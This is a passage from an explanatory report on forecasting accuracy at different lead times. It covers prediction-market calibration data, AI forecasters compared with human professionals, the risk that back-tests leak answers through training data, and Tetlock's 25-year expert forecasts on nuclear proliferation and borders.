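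Vaughan Williams and Reade then made their own wider comparison, using 19,277 poll results from 394 US elections, prices from the Iowa markets and two commercial exchanges (Intrade and Betfair), and repeated forecasts by up to 16 experts. They converted poll results into probabilities of winning with a regression that used only data available when each poll came out. For each method, they counted how often the favourite won and fitted a line relating forecasts to outcomes. A slope of 1 means the forecasts were neither too close to 50% nor too far from it, and a slope above 1 means they were too close, so favourites won more often than the forecasts implied.

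| Method | Favourite won | Slope, final week | Slope, 2–10 weeks before | Slope, 11–40 weeks before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 71% | 0.65 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Iowa contracts on the winner | 80% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Intrade | 84% | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Betfair | 86% | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Experts | 93% | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Markets picked the winner more often than polls did in all but three of the 40 weeks before an election. The experts were right every time between 21 and 38 weeks out and slightly less reliable after that. Outcomes fell much closer to the fitted line for the two commercial exchanges than for polls or experts.

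We can't use the first column to rank the methods, though, because each one covers different elections. The experts forecast only the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, so their 93% rests on three outcomes. Betfair's favourite was right in 99.8% of trades on the 2008 presidential race, but that is a single outcome, and the Democrats were favourites for all of the last 900 days. A statistical model based on economic growth, inflation and political history was right in 8 of 14 cases. Vaughan Williams and Reade tested it only one week before each election, when the latest economic data came out, so this result doesn't show how accurate the model is at long lead times.

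Comparing each market with itself at different lead times is more informative. Intrade's slope rises from 1.00 in the final week to 1.29 at 11 to 40 weeks, as the models predict. Betfair's slope is above 1 throughout but highest in the middle period. Iowa's is below 1 at every stage, the opposite bias. The $500 limit may be part of the reason, since tying up a small sum costs little, but with so few elections the difference could equally be chance.

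### What happened to contracts priced at 20 and 80 cents

Measuring the bias properly requires many unrelated events. Page and Clemen used 1,787 Intrade markets on politics, sport and other subjects, which ran for between one and 21 months. Contracts on the same election or tournament share an outcome, so they grouped the markets into 597 separate contests and drew ten trades at random from each contest. Otherwise a few races with tens of thousands of trades would have dominated the result.

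Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, so prices were too close to 50 cents. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. When Page and Clemen split the trades by time left, this bias was stronger for trades made more than 100 days before the outcome, in both political and non-political markets, although estimates for the smaller groups were noisier.

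Buying every 80-cent contract would have gained about 9% on average before fees. Page and Clemen calculate that this was worth doing only for traders with a low discount rate, who didn't mind waiting. That fits the theory that mispricing survives because correcting it isn't profitable. Their fitted curve is unreliable much beyond the data, however. When Maresca extended it to two years for events with true chances of 5% and 95%, it gave implausible errors of more than 30 percentage points.

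Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studies far more trades, 353 million of them in 429,000 contracts. They come from Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and they end in December 2025. For each group of trades Le fits two numbers, a and b, that turn a price p into the probability that past outcomes would have justified:

corrected probability = e^a p^b / (e^a p^b + (1 − p)^b)

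The number a corrects a tilt towards "yes" or "no". The slope b corrects prices that are too close to 50% (b above 1) or too far from it (b below 1). Because b applies to the log odds of the price, its values can't be compared with the slopes in the election table. When a is zero, this is the formula that the Good Judgment Project used to push its averages away from 50%, and b is the exponent that would have corrected past prices.

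On Kalshi, the average calibration slope across six topics and four trade sizes rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 beyond a month. Prices are not always so accurate near the end, since *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found Kalshi's sports prices badly miscalibrated in the final ten minutes of games. Beyond a month, the slope was 1.73 for politics, 1.74 for sport, 1.37 for weather and 0.96 for entertainment, where prices were about right. On Polymarket, the slope for politics beyond a month was only 1.08.

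The table shows how these slopes, with a = 0, adjust the price of a political contract more than a month before it closes.

| Market price | Corrected with Kalshi's slope (1.73) | Corrected with Polymarket's slope (1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 81% | 71% |
| 20 cents | 8% | 18% |
| 5 cents | 0.6% | 4% |

The correction needed for Kalshi's prices is close to what Page and Clemen found for politics on Intrade, where 20-cent contracts paid out 10.9% of the time. The correction is proportionally largest at low prices. A 5-cent contract on Kalshi has about a 1 in 160 chance of paying out, while the same price on Polymarket needs hardly any correction. Polymarket's political markets had about nine times as many trades as Kalshi's, which may have kept their prices more accurate, but Le's data are not enough to identify the cause.

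The 5-cent figure is the least reliable in the table. Le used only trades between 5 and 95 cents, so 5 cents is at the edge of the data and lower prices are outside it. The tilt a averages close to zero for Kalshi's political contracts, but it varies between groups of trades, and a value of 0.5 would raise the 5-cent figure from 0.6% to 1%. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so its prices can't represent a chance of one in a thousand.

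Le's longest category, "beyond a month," combines contracts that had five weeks to run with those that had two years or more, and Kalshi's trades go back only to July 2021. The data include only settled contracts, so those with distant deadlines appear only if they settled early, which is the bias Lehmann described. A slope of 1.73 may be too low for a five-year contract, as the theory implies, or too high, and we cannot determine which from these data.

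The political slopes still rise with lead time when the same contracts are compared throughout. The rise therefore doesn't seem to come from a change in the mix of contracts, many of which exist for only a few hours or days. Le followed 2,859 contracts that traded in all four periods, from the last day to more than a month before closing. Between the last day and the period beyond a month, their political slopes rose from 1.34 to 1.63 and their sports slopes from 0.89 to 1.37. The estimates are still much less precise than one would expect from 353 million trades, because trades on one event share an outcome. After Le accounted for this, about half of the variation in slopes between groups of trades was noise.

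Larger trades were not better calibrated either. Kalshi's political trades of more than 100 contracts had a calibration slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for single-contract trades. If large traders had better information, their slope should be closer to 1. The gap was not reliable on Polymarket.

These findings are consistent with the good overall calibration that Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues reported for four forecasting platforms, because an average over all kinds of question can hide a strong bias in one kind. Politics made up only 3% of Kalshi's contracts. Technology is not one of Le's six topics, and on Polymarket it falls into a large leftover group that Le did not analyse. The slopes therefore provide no tested correction for a contract on a scientific breakthrough, such as Kalshi's on the P versus NP problem in computer science.

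### Paying traders to wait

If the cost of waiting causes the bias, exchanges can remove it by paying traders a return while their money is tied up. Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns suited to each trader's appetite for risk. Kalshi and Polymarket use a simpler version, paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by early 2026 they paid 3.25% and 4%, respectively.

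If the price of the five-year contract stayed at $0.50, interest of 4% a year would add $0.10 and double the trader's expected return to 40%. That is well above the bond's 21.7% but below the 61% that a stock fund would earn at 10% a year, so traders who would otherwise hold shares have a reason to stay away. The exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid for it, so the interest halves if the price falls to $0.25. Unlike a bondholder, a trader who loses the bet loses the whole stake.

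Maresca tested the idea with AI traders, because too few long contracts had settled since the exchanges began to pay interest. Each simulated market had ten agents running on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, each with $10,000. Half had instructions to be highly tolerant of risk and half to be moderately so. The agents did not know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, but each privately saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. They then traded for ten rounds, after which they could put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one. The markets settled after either four days or two years, and they either paid interest on positions or did not. Maresca ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations.

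| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of agents' wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error without interest and 0.12 with it, so interest removed about 83% of the effect. Even without interest, the effect was small compared with the error of about six points predicted by Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to match the experiment, in which an event with a 5% probability would trade at 11.5 cents. The wait reduced participation far more than it affected prices, and interest restored most of the participation. Interest did little to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, which was still 1.15 points wider in the two-year markets with interest than in the four-day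 ones.

The 83% is a rough estimate because it is a ratio of two small numbers, and the estimate that interest removed 0.60 points has a standard error of nearly 0.3. When Maresca measured prices by the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, the effect of the longer wait on the final price fell to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The design probably also understates the problem on real exchanges. Two hundred draws gave every agent a good estimate of the true chance, so a few willing traders were enough to keep the price about right. People considering a bet on an event several years away often have thin evidence and disagree widely, and when most of them stay out, the price doesn't reflect what they know. After a pilot, Maresca also dropped agents with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely traded. No news arrived during the simulated two years, and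 agents could not sell after the tenth round. Language models may also weigh a distant payoff differently from people.

Page and Clemen found that events priced at 80 cents on Intrade happened 87.4% of the time. Maresca suggests that much of the mispricing in earlier studies may have been legitimate uncertainty about distant events, but that doesn't explain this gap. Legitimate uncertainty would keep prices closer to the base rate, and events priced at 80 cents would still happen 80% of the time.

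A comparison of the real exchanges suggests that interest is not the main explanation. Polymarket paid no interest until the last four months of Le's data, whereas Kalshi had paid it for more than a year, yet Kalshi's prices on political events were more biased than Polymarket's long before the outcome. This evidence is weak because the exchanges differ in many other ways, including their fees, users and trading volume. A better test would compare similar long contracts with and without interest on the same exchange, but even the oldest of Kalshi's interest-paying contracts have had little more than two years to settle.

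## Public forecasting platforms and AI forecasters by lead time

Forecasters on Manifold bet play money, and those on Metaculus earn points for accuracy, so neither group gives up interest on real money while waiting for an outcome. If that lost interest were the main reason early forecasts go wrong, both platforms should do well on distant questions. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues pooled forecasts from both platforms with forecasts from Kalshi and Polymarket in the million-question study mentioned earlier, published in October 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Forecasts were well calibrated overall, and this held broadly across the platforms, with and without real money.

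### A million questions on four platforms

A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts on resolved contracts and questions from a ten-year period. The forecasts covered 12 domains, including elections, geopolitics, technology and security, and lead times from a few hours to several years. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the information had yet to arrive. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, as good forecasters should when they have more information.

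However, a quarter of a contract's life is one day for a four-day contract and a year for a four-year one, and many contracts on these exchanges last only hours or days. Good calibration at that stage therefore doesn't show that a price is reliable three years before the outcome. An earlier abstract, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok quotes, leaves out this conclusion and adds that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events.

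The published version also reports systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections. An overall average can hide such errors, especially when they run in opposite directions.

The underestimate in election markets is hard to correct. Prices for all the candidates in a race add up to about $1 and one candidate wins, so the average price across a full list of candidates has to be about right, and adding a few points to every candidate would make the forecasts worse. The underestimate may come from favourites, which political markets have often underpriced, or from questions about a single candidate or party.

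The overestimate for technology fits the tendency of Metaculus forecasters to give unscheduled events too high a chance. The true overestimate may be larger, because the study includes only resolved questions and the bias Lehmann described could have hidden part of it. But the estimate covers ten years and every kind of technology question, so it may not hold for AI milestones, many of which arrived earlier than expected.

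### Do the platforms add information?

Decker, who objected that a market can be well calibrated but uninformative, also compared market prices with other forecasts by Brier score. The markets consistently beat every kind of forecast he tried except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. On geopolitical questions, they also beat ViEWS, an Uppsala University system that forecasts deaths in combat. But this advantage depends on the subject, as Dudley and Magdaleno found that markets did worse than simple baselines on infectious disease.

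Decker also tested whether more money makes prices more accurate. He looked at money that reached markets more or less by chance, because people usually bet more on questions that interest them, and those may be easier or harder than average. Polymarket's records show what each trader bought and what happened to it. Traders who win a bet tend to spend much of the money in the kinds of market they already use. Suppose two traders take opposite sides of an even bet on an election, and one of them usually trades on New York's weather and the other on basketball. The election result then sends extra money to weather markets or to basketball markets more or less at random.

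The extra money did not change prices in the short run, so it did not change their accuracy either. Decker thinks markets may still benefit when traders expect a lot of money to be at stake, since that gives them a reason to build better forecasting methods in advance. His result is evidence against the simple explanation that Polymarket's political prices are less biased than Kalshi's because Polymarket has more trading. It is weak evidence about distant contracts, because a trader with a windfall still has to wait years for them to pay out.

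### Which questions people ask, and when they last answered

Exchanges list questions that people want to bet on. According to Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything*, betting spiked in November 2024 because people staked $400 million on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on the scandal over Romania's annulled presidential election. The article finds that what people bet on best matches what readers want to know when the questions track risks, such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday or a US bank will fail by the end of January. These questions are useful, but their lead times are days or weeks.

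The choice of questions can even make forecasts seem to improve with lead time. Suppose the event happens in 40% of a platform's one-month questions but 5% of its three-year questions. A forecaster who knows only these base rates would expect a Brier score of 0.24 on the short questions and 0.0475 on the long ones (lower is better). The long-range forecasts would look about five times as accurate, but only because most of the long questions are about unlikely events.

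Old forecasts distort the comparison in a different way. If the right forecast for a question is 50% when it opens and 90% a month before it resolves, but only half the forecasters update, the average in the last month is 70%. That average has an expected score of 0.13, while an up-to-date forecast would have 0.09. Since the expected score at the opening was 0.25, the score improves by 0.12 instead of 0.16, and accuracy seems to depend less on lead time than it does. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its community forecast, but this can't help if nobody has returned to the question for a year.

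Both problems affect comparisons between people and AI. A program can update its forecast on every question on a platform each morning, while people visit the questions that interest them. An AI forecaster could beat a human crowd on a long-range question simply because its forecast was newer.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design of an AI forecaster as a leading general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. The program gives the model tools and instructions, including advice on when to hand part of the work to other copies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one such system, which searches high-quality news sources and produces several forecasts of the same event. A supervising model reconciles these forecasts, and a final statistical step corrects biases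 common in language models, much as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm adjusted its averages.

The main test for these systems is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every day it draws new questions about future events from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting platforms and data series such as economic statistics. *AIA Forecaster* matched human superforecasters on this test in 2025. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning the two were "statistically indistinguishable" (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close.

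Many of the people comparing AI with human forecasters have a financial interest in the result. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, and Good Judgment Inc sells the predictions of human superforecasters. Metaculus's contests are useful because they have compared bots with its paid professionals under similar rules for several seasons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

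| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus bases these points on the log score, and one point is roughly a 1% relative difference in the probability given to what happened. The professionals' 20-point lead in the spring of 2025 was like giving the correct answer a 67% probability when the bots gave it 55%. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 70.2% instead of 70%.

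The p-value for the summer 2026 result is 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side. They rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but they don't establish that the two teams are equal. A six-point lead would be like 70% against 66%, which matters to someone who relies on hundreds of forecasts.

Professionals still did better in the individual rankings, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. There were only ten professionals and 274 bots, so the bots had many more chances to reach the top by luck. Averaging forecasts helped only when the bots were good. A team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Similarly, a small group of superforecasters did better than a much larger ordinary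 crowd in the IARPA tournament.

Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. The evidence that AI forecasters equal the best people is stronger than the evidence that they beat them, although bots do win some contests. A bot led the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on August 20, with 661 points against 621 for the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

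### How AI forecasters do at different lead times

These contests mostly test short lead times. ForecastBench dates from 2024, so its oldest questions had been open for only about two years at the July 2026 announcement. Metaculus published its summer results on December 1, so few of the questions it scored can have been open for much more than half a year. Parity on such questions is an achievement, but it doesn't show who would do better at a lead time of five years.

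Trading profits are also weak evidence about accuracy at long lead times. Alexander met the founder of a company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The money had to double roughly every two weeks, so the profits must have come mostly from contracts that settled soon or whose prices moved quickly. The example may also be unrepresentative, because founders with losing systems are less likely to describe them at a conference.

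Prophet Arena, the live test behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, has compared model and market forecasts of the same events at several points before the outcome. Some models beat the market early but lost to it near the end, partly because markets incorporate late news faster. The prediction polls in the IARPA tournament had a similar early advantage over markets that also shrank as the outcome approached.

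An AI forecaster may be able to beat a market's early prices without much information about the event. More than a month before the outcome, political contracts priced at 20 cents on Kalshi have about an 8% chance of paying out. A program that changed every such price to 8% would beat the market's expected Brier score by 0.0144 per question, the square of the 12-point error, without reading any news. A fairer test would compare the AI with a market price corrected for this bias. If the AI still won, its forecasts would have to reflect information about the event that the market price didn't.

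*AIA Forecaster* suggests that AI forecasts can add information that market prices lack. On a set of questions from heavily traded markets, the system did worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the price alone. Dana and colleagues had found that combining traders' stated beliefs with prices also did better than prices alone. For distant questions, where prices are least reliable, combining the system's forecast with the price seems more sensible than using either alone, although the system's results don't show how the best mixture changes with lead time.

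### When a better model extrapolates too confidently

Some long-range forecasts must give a probability distribution over a range of values, such as next year's price or population, instead of the probability of one event. A May 2026 paper found "inverse scaling" on this task, meaning that more capable models did worse. The more capable models recognised growth in the data and projected it forward, but the growth later stopped.

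If a quantity stands at 100 after growing 5% a month for two years, a capable model might forecast 180 a year from now, with a range of 165 to 195. A weaker model that missed the trend might give a range of 80 to 200. If growth stops after next month, the quantity will end the year near 105. The weaker model's range includes this value, but the stronger model assigned it almost no probability and gets a very poor log score. If growth continues, the stronger model scores much better.

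Longer lead times give a trend more chances to break. If a trend has a 3% chance of breaking each month, it has a 97% chance of surviving the next month, a 69% chance of surviving a year and a 33% chance of surviving three years. A model that is justifiably confident in the trend for next month would be overconfident if it gave almost the same probability three years ahead. Good forecasters would assign some probability to the trend continuing and spread the rest over the ways it might end.

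How badly the stronger models do depends on how many trends in the test broke. Their habit of confidently forecasting that trends will continue would help them on a test where most trends did. The finding is therefore a reason to check how widely a model spreads its long-range forecasts, but it doesn't establish that weaker models are generally better for distant questions.

Alexander also points out that nobody yet knows how quickly AI forecasters' accuracy falls on other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. An example is how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Researchers can score such a forecast only if the condition comes true. If the condition has a one-in-ten chance, they need about ten times as many questions to collect the same amount of evidence.

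### Why tests on past questions can leak the answer

Testing an AI's five-year forecasts on future events takes five years, so researchers may use back-tests instead. For example, they might ask a model in 2026 to forecast, as if it were 2021, events whose outcomes are already known. The model's training data may include those outcomes, which would make the test unreliable.

The most direct leak comes from training. Developers state a cutoff date for a model's training text, but the date may be inaccurate, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Text from after an event can hint at the outcome without mentioning it. For example, the name of a country's finance minister in 2024 is a strong hint about who won its 2023 election. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned may not work.

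Search tools can also leak later information to a model. Researchers can limit a search to pages from before the forecast date, but publishers often update an old page without changing its date. The choice of questions can give answers away too. Someone writing questions today about 2020 will naturally ask whether a new coronavirus will cause a pandemic, which hardly anyone was asking in early 2019. A model could learn that the events people ask about usually happened.

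Even a small leak can decide a comparison. If a forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and a leak reveals the answers to one question in ten, the score falls to 0.144. This 10% improvement matches the lower end of the advantage that polls had over markets in the 2017 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues. Companies that sell AI forecasts also have little reason to look hard for leaks in their own tests.

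ForecastBench and Prophet Arena ask about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, but scoring has to wait for the outcomes. A fair five-year back-test needs a model whose training data ended at least five years ago. Such a model is far weaker than those of 2026, so its results would not show how well current models forecast. Researchers can record what today's models predict for 2031, but developers will probably have replaced those models by the time the forecasts can be scored.

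## Expert predictions checked 5 to 25 years later

Researchers can test long-range forecasts without waiting by scoring ones written down decades ago. The most useful set comes from Philip Tetlock, who asked specialists in the 1980s for probabilities about world politics. Audits of old technology forecasts cover many more predictions, but the forecasters rarely stated probabilities.

### What *Expert Political Judgment* showed

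Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported how accurate specialists' forecasts were for some 60 countries, mostly one to five years ahead. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Tetlock compared the specialists' forecasts with a baseline that gave each answer an equal chance.

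Tetlock and colleagues reject the conclusion, which many readers drew, that experts do no better than the chimpanzee. Tetlock had come close to saying so himself. *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes an article he co-wrote, which put most experts "only marginally" ahead of the chimpanzee at five years. The book's scores, which Open Philanthropy reproduced in its 2019 review, show where the popular conclusion is wrong.

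On forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' discrimination score was 0.027, which means that they predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes. On longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, it was 0.021, or about 13%. Their calibration errors were 0.023 and 0.026, which means that their probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 and 16 percentage points. The chimpanzee gives each of three answers a probability of one third, so its discrimination score is zero, and it has no calibration error when exactly one answer must come true. The experts knew something about which outcomes were likelier, but their calibration error nearly cancelled this advantage in the Brier score and left them close to the chimpanzee overall.

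In other results from the book, however, people forecasting outside their own field did about as well as the experts. The discrimination scores were 0.023 and 0.021, and the people outside their field had a slightly smaller calibration error on the longer forecasts. Experts also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

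The book has almost no evidence on forecasting beyond five years, although people sometimes cite it as proof that such forecasting is futile. By 2005, only a few of its ten-year forecasts and none of its 25-year ones had come due.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four members of the first group and 11 of the second were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second were experts on borders. Well-educated generalists served as the comparison group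 on each topic.

Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast uses the actual frequencies, which nobody knew in advance.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
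| No-change forecast | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, experts' average error across lead times of 5, 10 and 25 years was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Experts only matched the baselines at five years, but at 10 and 25 years their error was at most about half that of the better baseline. Nearly all of their advantage over non-experts came from better discrimination (0.046 against 0.023, where higher is better).

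Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to critics. These averages show what the experts got right.

| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
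| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The averages and spreads that Tetlock and colleagues report imply that slightly more than half of the experts' advantage at 25 years came from the three countries that went nuclear, and the rest from giving lower chances to countries that did not. When experts gave a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-experts, so they were not simply raising false alarms.

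Expertise made no difference on borders, where experts' error averaged 0.097 and non-experts' 0.092. Both groups beat the base-rate forecast, but their error grew by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 on proliferation. Some of that growth occurred because more borders had changed by year 25, which makes the questions harder for any method. But the forecasters' advantage also shrank, from about a third less error than the base-rate forecast at five years to about an eighth less at 25.

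Another measure, the area under the curve, separates skill from the difficulty that comes with a higher base rate. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. As the lead time grew from 5 to 25 years, proliferation experts' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while non-experts' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Some questions therefore remain predictable 25 years ahead, and how fast skill fades depends heavily on the subject.

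### How much weight 47 forecasters can bear

The proliferation result depends on three events. Tetlock and colleagues counted each forecasting year and each lead time separately, so the ten positive outcomes are Pakistan's 1998 tests counted five times, North Korea's 2006 test counted three times and India's 1998 tests counted twice. The statistical test of the experts' advantage treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

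Forecasters also spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3% had to say 0% or 10%. Tetlock told them to answer 0% when the chance seemed closer to 0% than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. The study therefore can't show whether experts can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. They acknowledge that this makes the questions easier than a random sample. The original project also included 25-year questions on carbon emissions per person and on disasters such as mass starvation, but the 2024 study does not score those forecasts.

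The researchers also tested how much the result would change if history had gone differently. Treating Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increased the experts' advantage, because they had thought Iran more likely to become one than non-experts had. Also counting Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia as nuclear powers, as if Iran had set off an arms race, cut the gap between the two groups' Brier scores from 0.03 to 0.02.

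In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts put it at 5% within ten years and non-experts at 13%, so the experts scored better when it didn't happen. If someone had used a nuclear weapon by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. At longer lead times the two groups' estimates converged, at about 30% by 2047 and 40% by 2097. Their answers also depended more on theory as the lead time grew, apparently because they had less evidence to go on. The correlation between seeing nuclear deterrence as fragile and expecting nuclear use rose from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100.

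Combining forecasts helped most at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, the best method treated forecasters as holding different information and added together their departures from the base rate. At 25 years, a plain average did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at that range people disagreed mainly because of random error, which averaging reduces. If so, the Good Judgment Project's practice of pushing averages away from 50% is risky on distant questions, because it assumes that each person knows something the others don't.

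### Why expertise helped on one topic and not the other

Poast, one of three scholars who published comments on the study, argued in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that building a bomb is so technical that well-informed outsiders can misjudge it, usually by overestimating how easy it is. Border disputes, in Poast's view, require less technical knowledge, so outsiders can follow them about as well as specialists. The country forecasts support only part of this argument. Non-experts overestimated the chances of most countries that never built a bomb, but they also underestimated the chances of the three that did.

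Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, offered a better-fitting explanation. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, non-experts may have reasoned from the theory that states in a dangerous world will want their own nuclear weapons. That theory gives too much weight to Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and it leaves out the sanctions, alliances and domestic politics that hold governments back. Non-experts gave higher chances than experts did to six of the eight non-nuclear states that the theory singles out.

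Treisman argues in *What is predictable?* (2024) that the value of expertise depends on how regular the causes are. If they are very regular, everyone forecasts well, and if they are very irregular, nobody does, so expertise helps only in between. Proliferation has a fairly short list of conditions, such as technical means, a perceived threat and a government willing to accept sanctions, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues agreed, and proposed a follow-up tournament for 2024 to 2049 to test whether a checklist could turn generalists into instant experts on regular topics. The explanation is plausible, but with only two topics to compare, almost any difference between them could fit the results.

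Poast also questioned whether unconditional forecasts are worth scoring, because good theories make conditional predictions. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability, which assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so Poast considers the prediction quite accurate. That is too generous, since nobody can score a forecast whose condition never came true. Tetlock and colleagues accepted the practical point that officials would rather know how tighter sanctions would change Iran's behaviour than have a single probability.

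Poast also praised the forecasters for classifying more than 90% of cases correctly. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting no change would have been correct about 92% of the time on proliferation and 85% on borders, compared with 96% and 90% for the experts.

### Audits of old technology forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated how each forecast had turned out. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. The best-rated included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst included human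 hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45% is good depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to happen, because they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, and the first list had to be likelier than that. On that reading they were very overconfident. Giving every innovation a 92.5% chance would have given a Brier score of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

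The accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts varied widely by field. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, against less than about half in every other field. Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) gives a likely reason. Anyone who assumed in 1966 that materials, transport and medicines would keep progressing at their past pace, as Kahn's institute did, would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large field where progress went faster than the past suggested. General optimism about technology therefore led to more accurate forecasts in computing than elsewhere, so the 80% doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener knew in advance which field would keep up its pace.

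A hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, is also hard to judge without a baseline. A rate of 45% is poor if informed people in 1967 would have expected 60% of the innovations to happen and impressive if they would have expected 20%, but nobody asked them at the time.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and shorter lead times better than longer ones. But forecasters tend to use quantitative methods for subjects with long data series and steady trends, which may be easier to forecast by any method.

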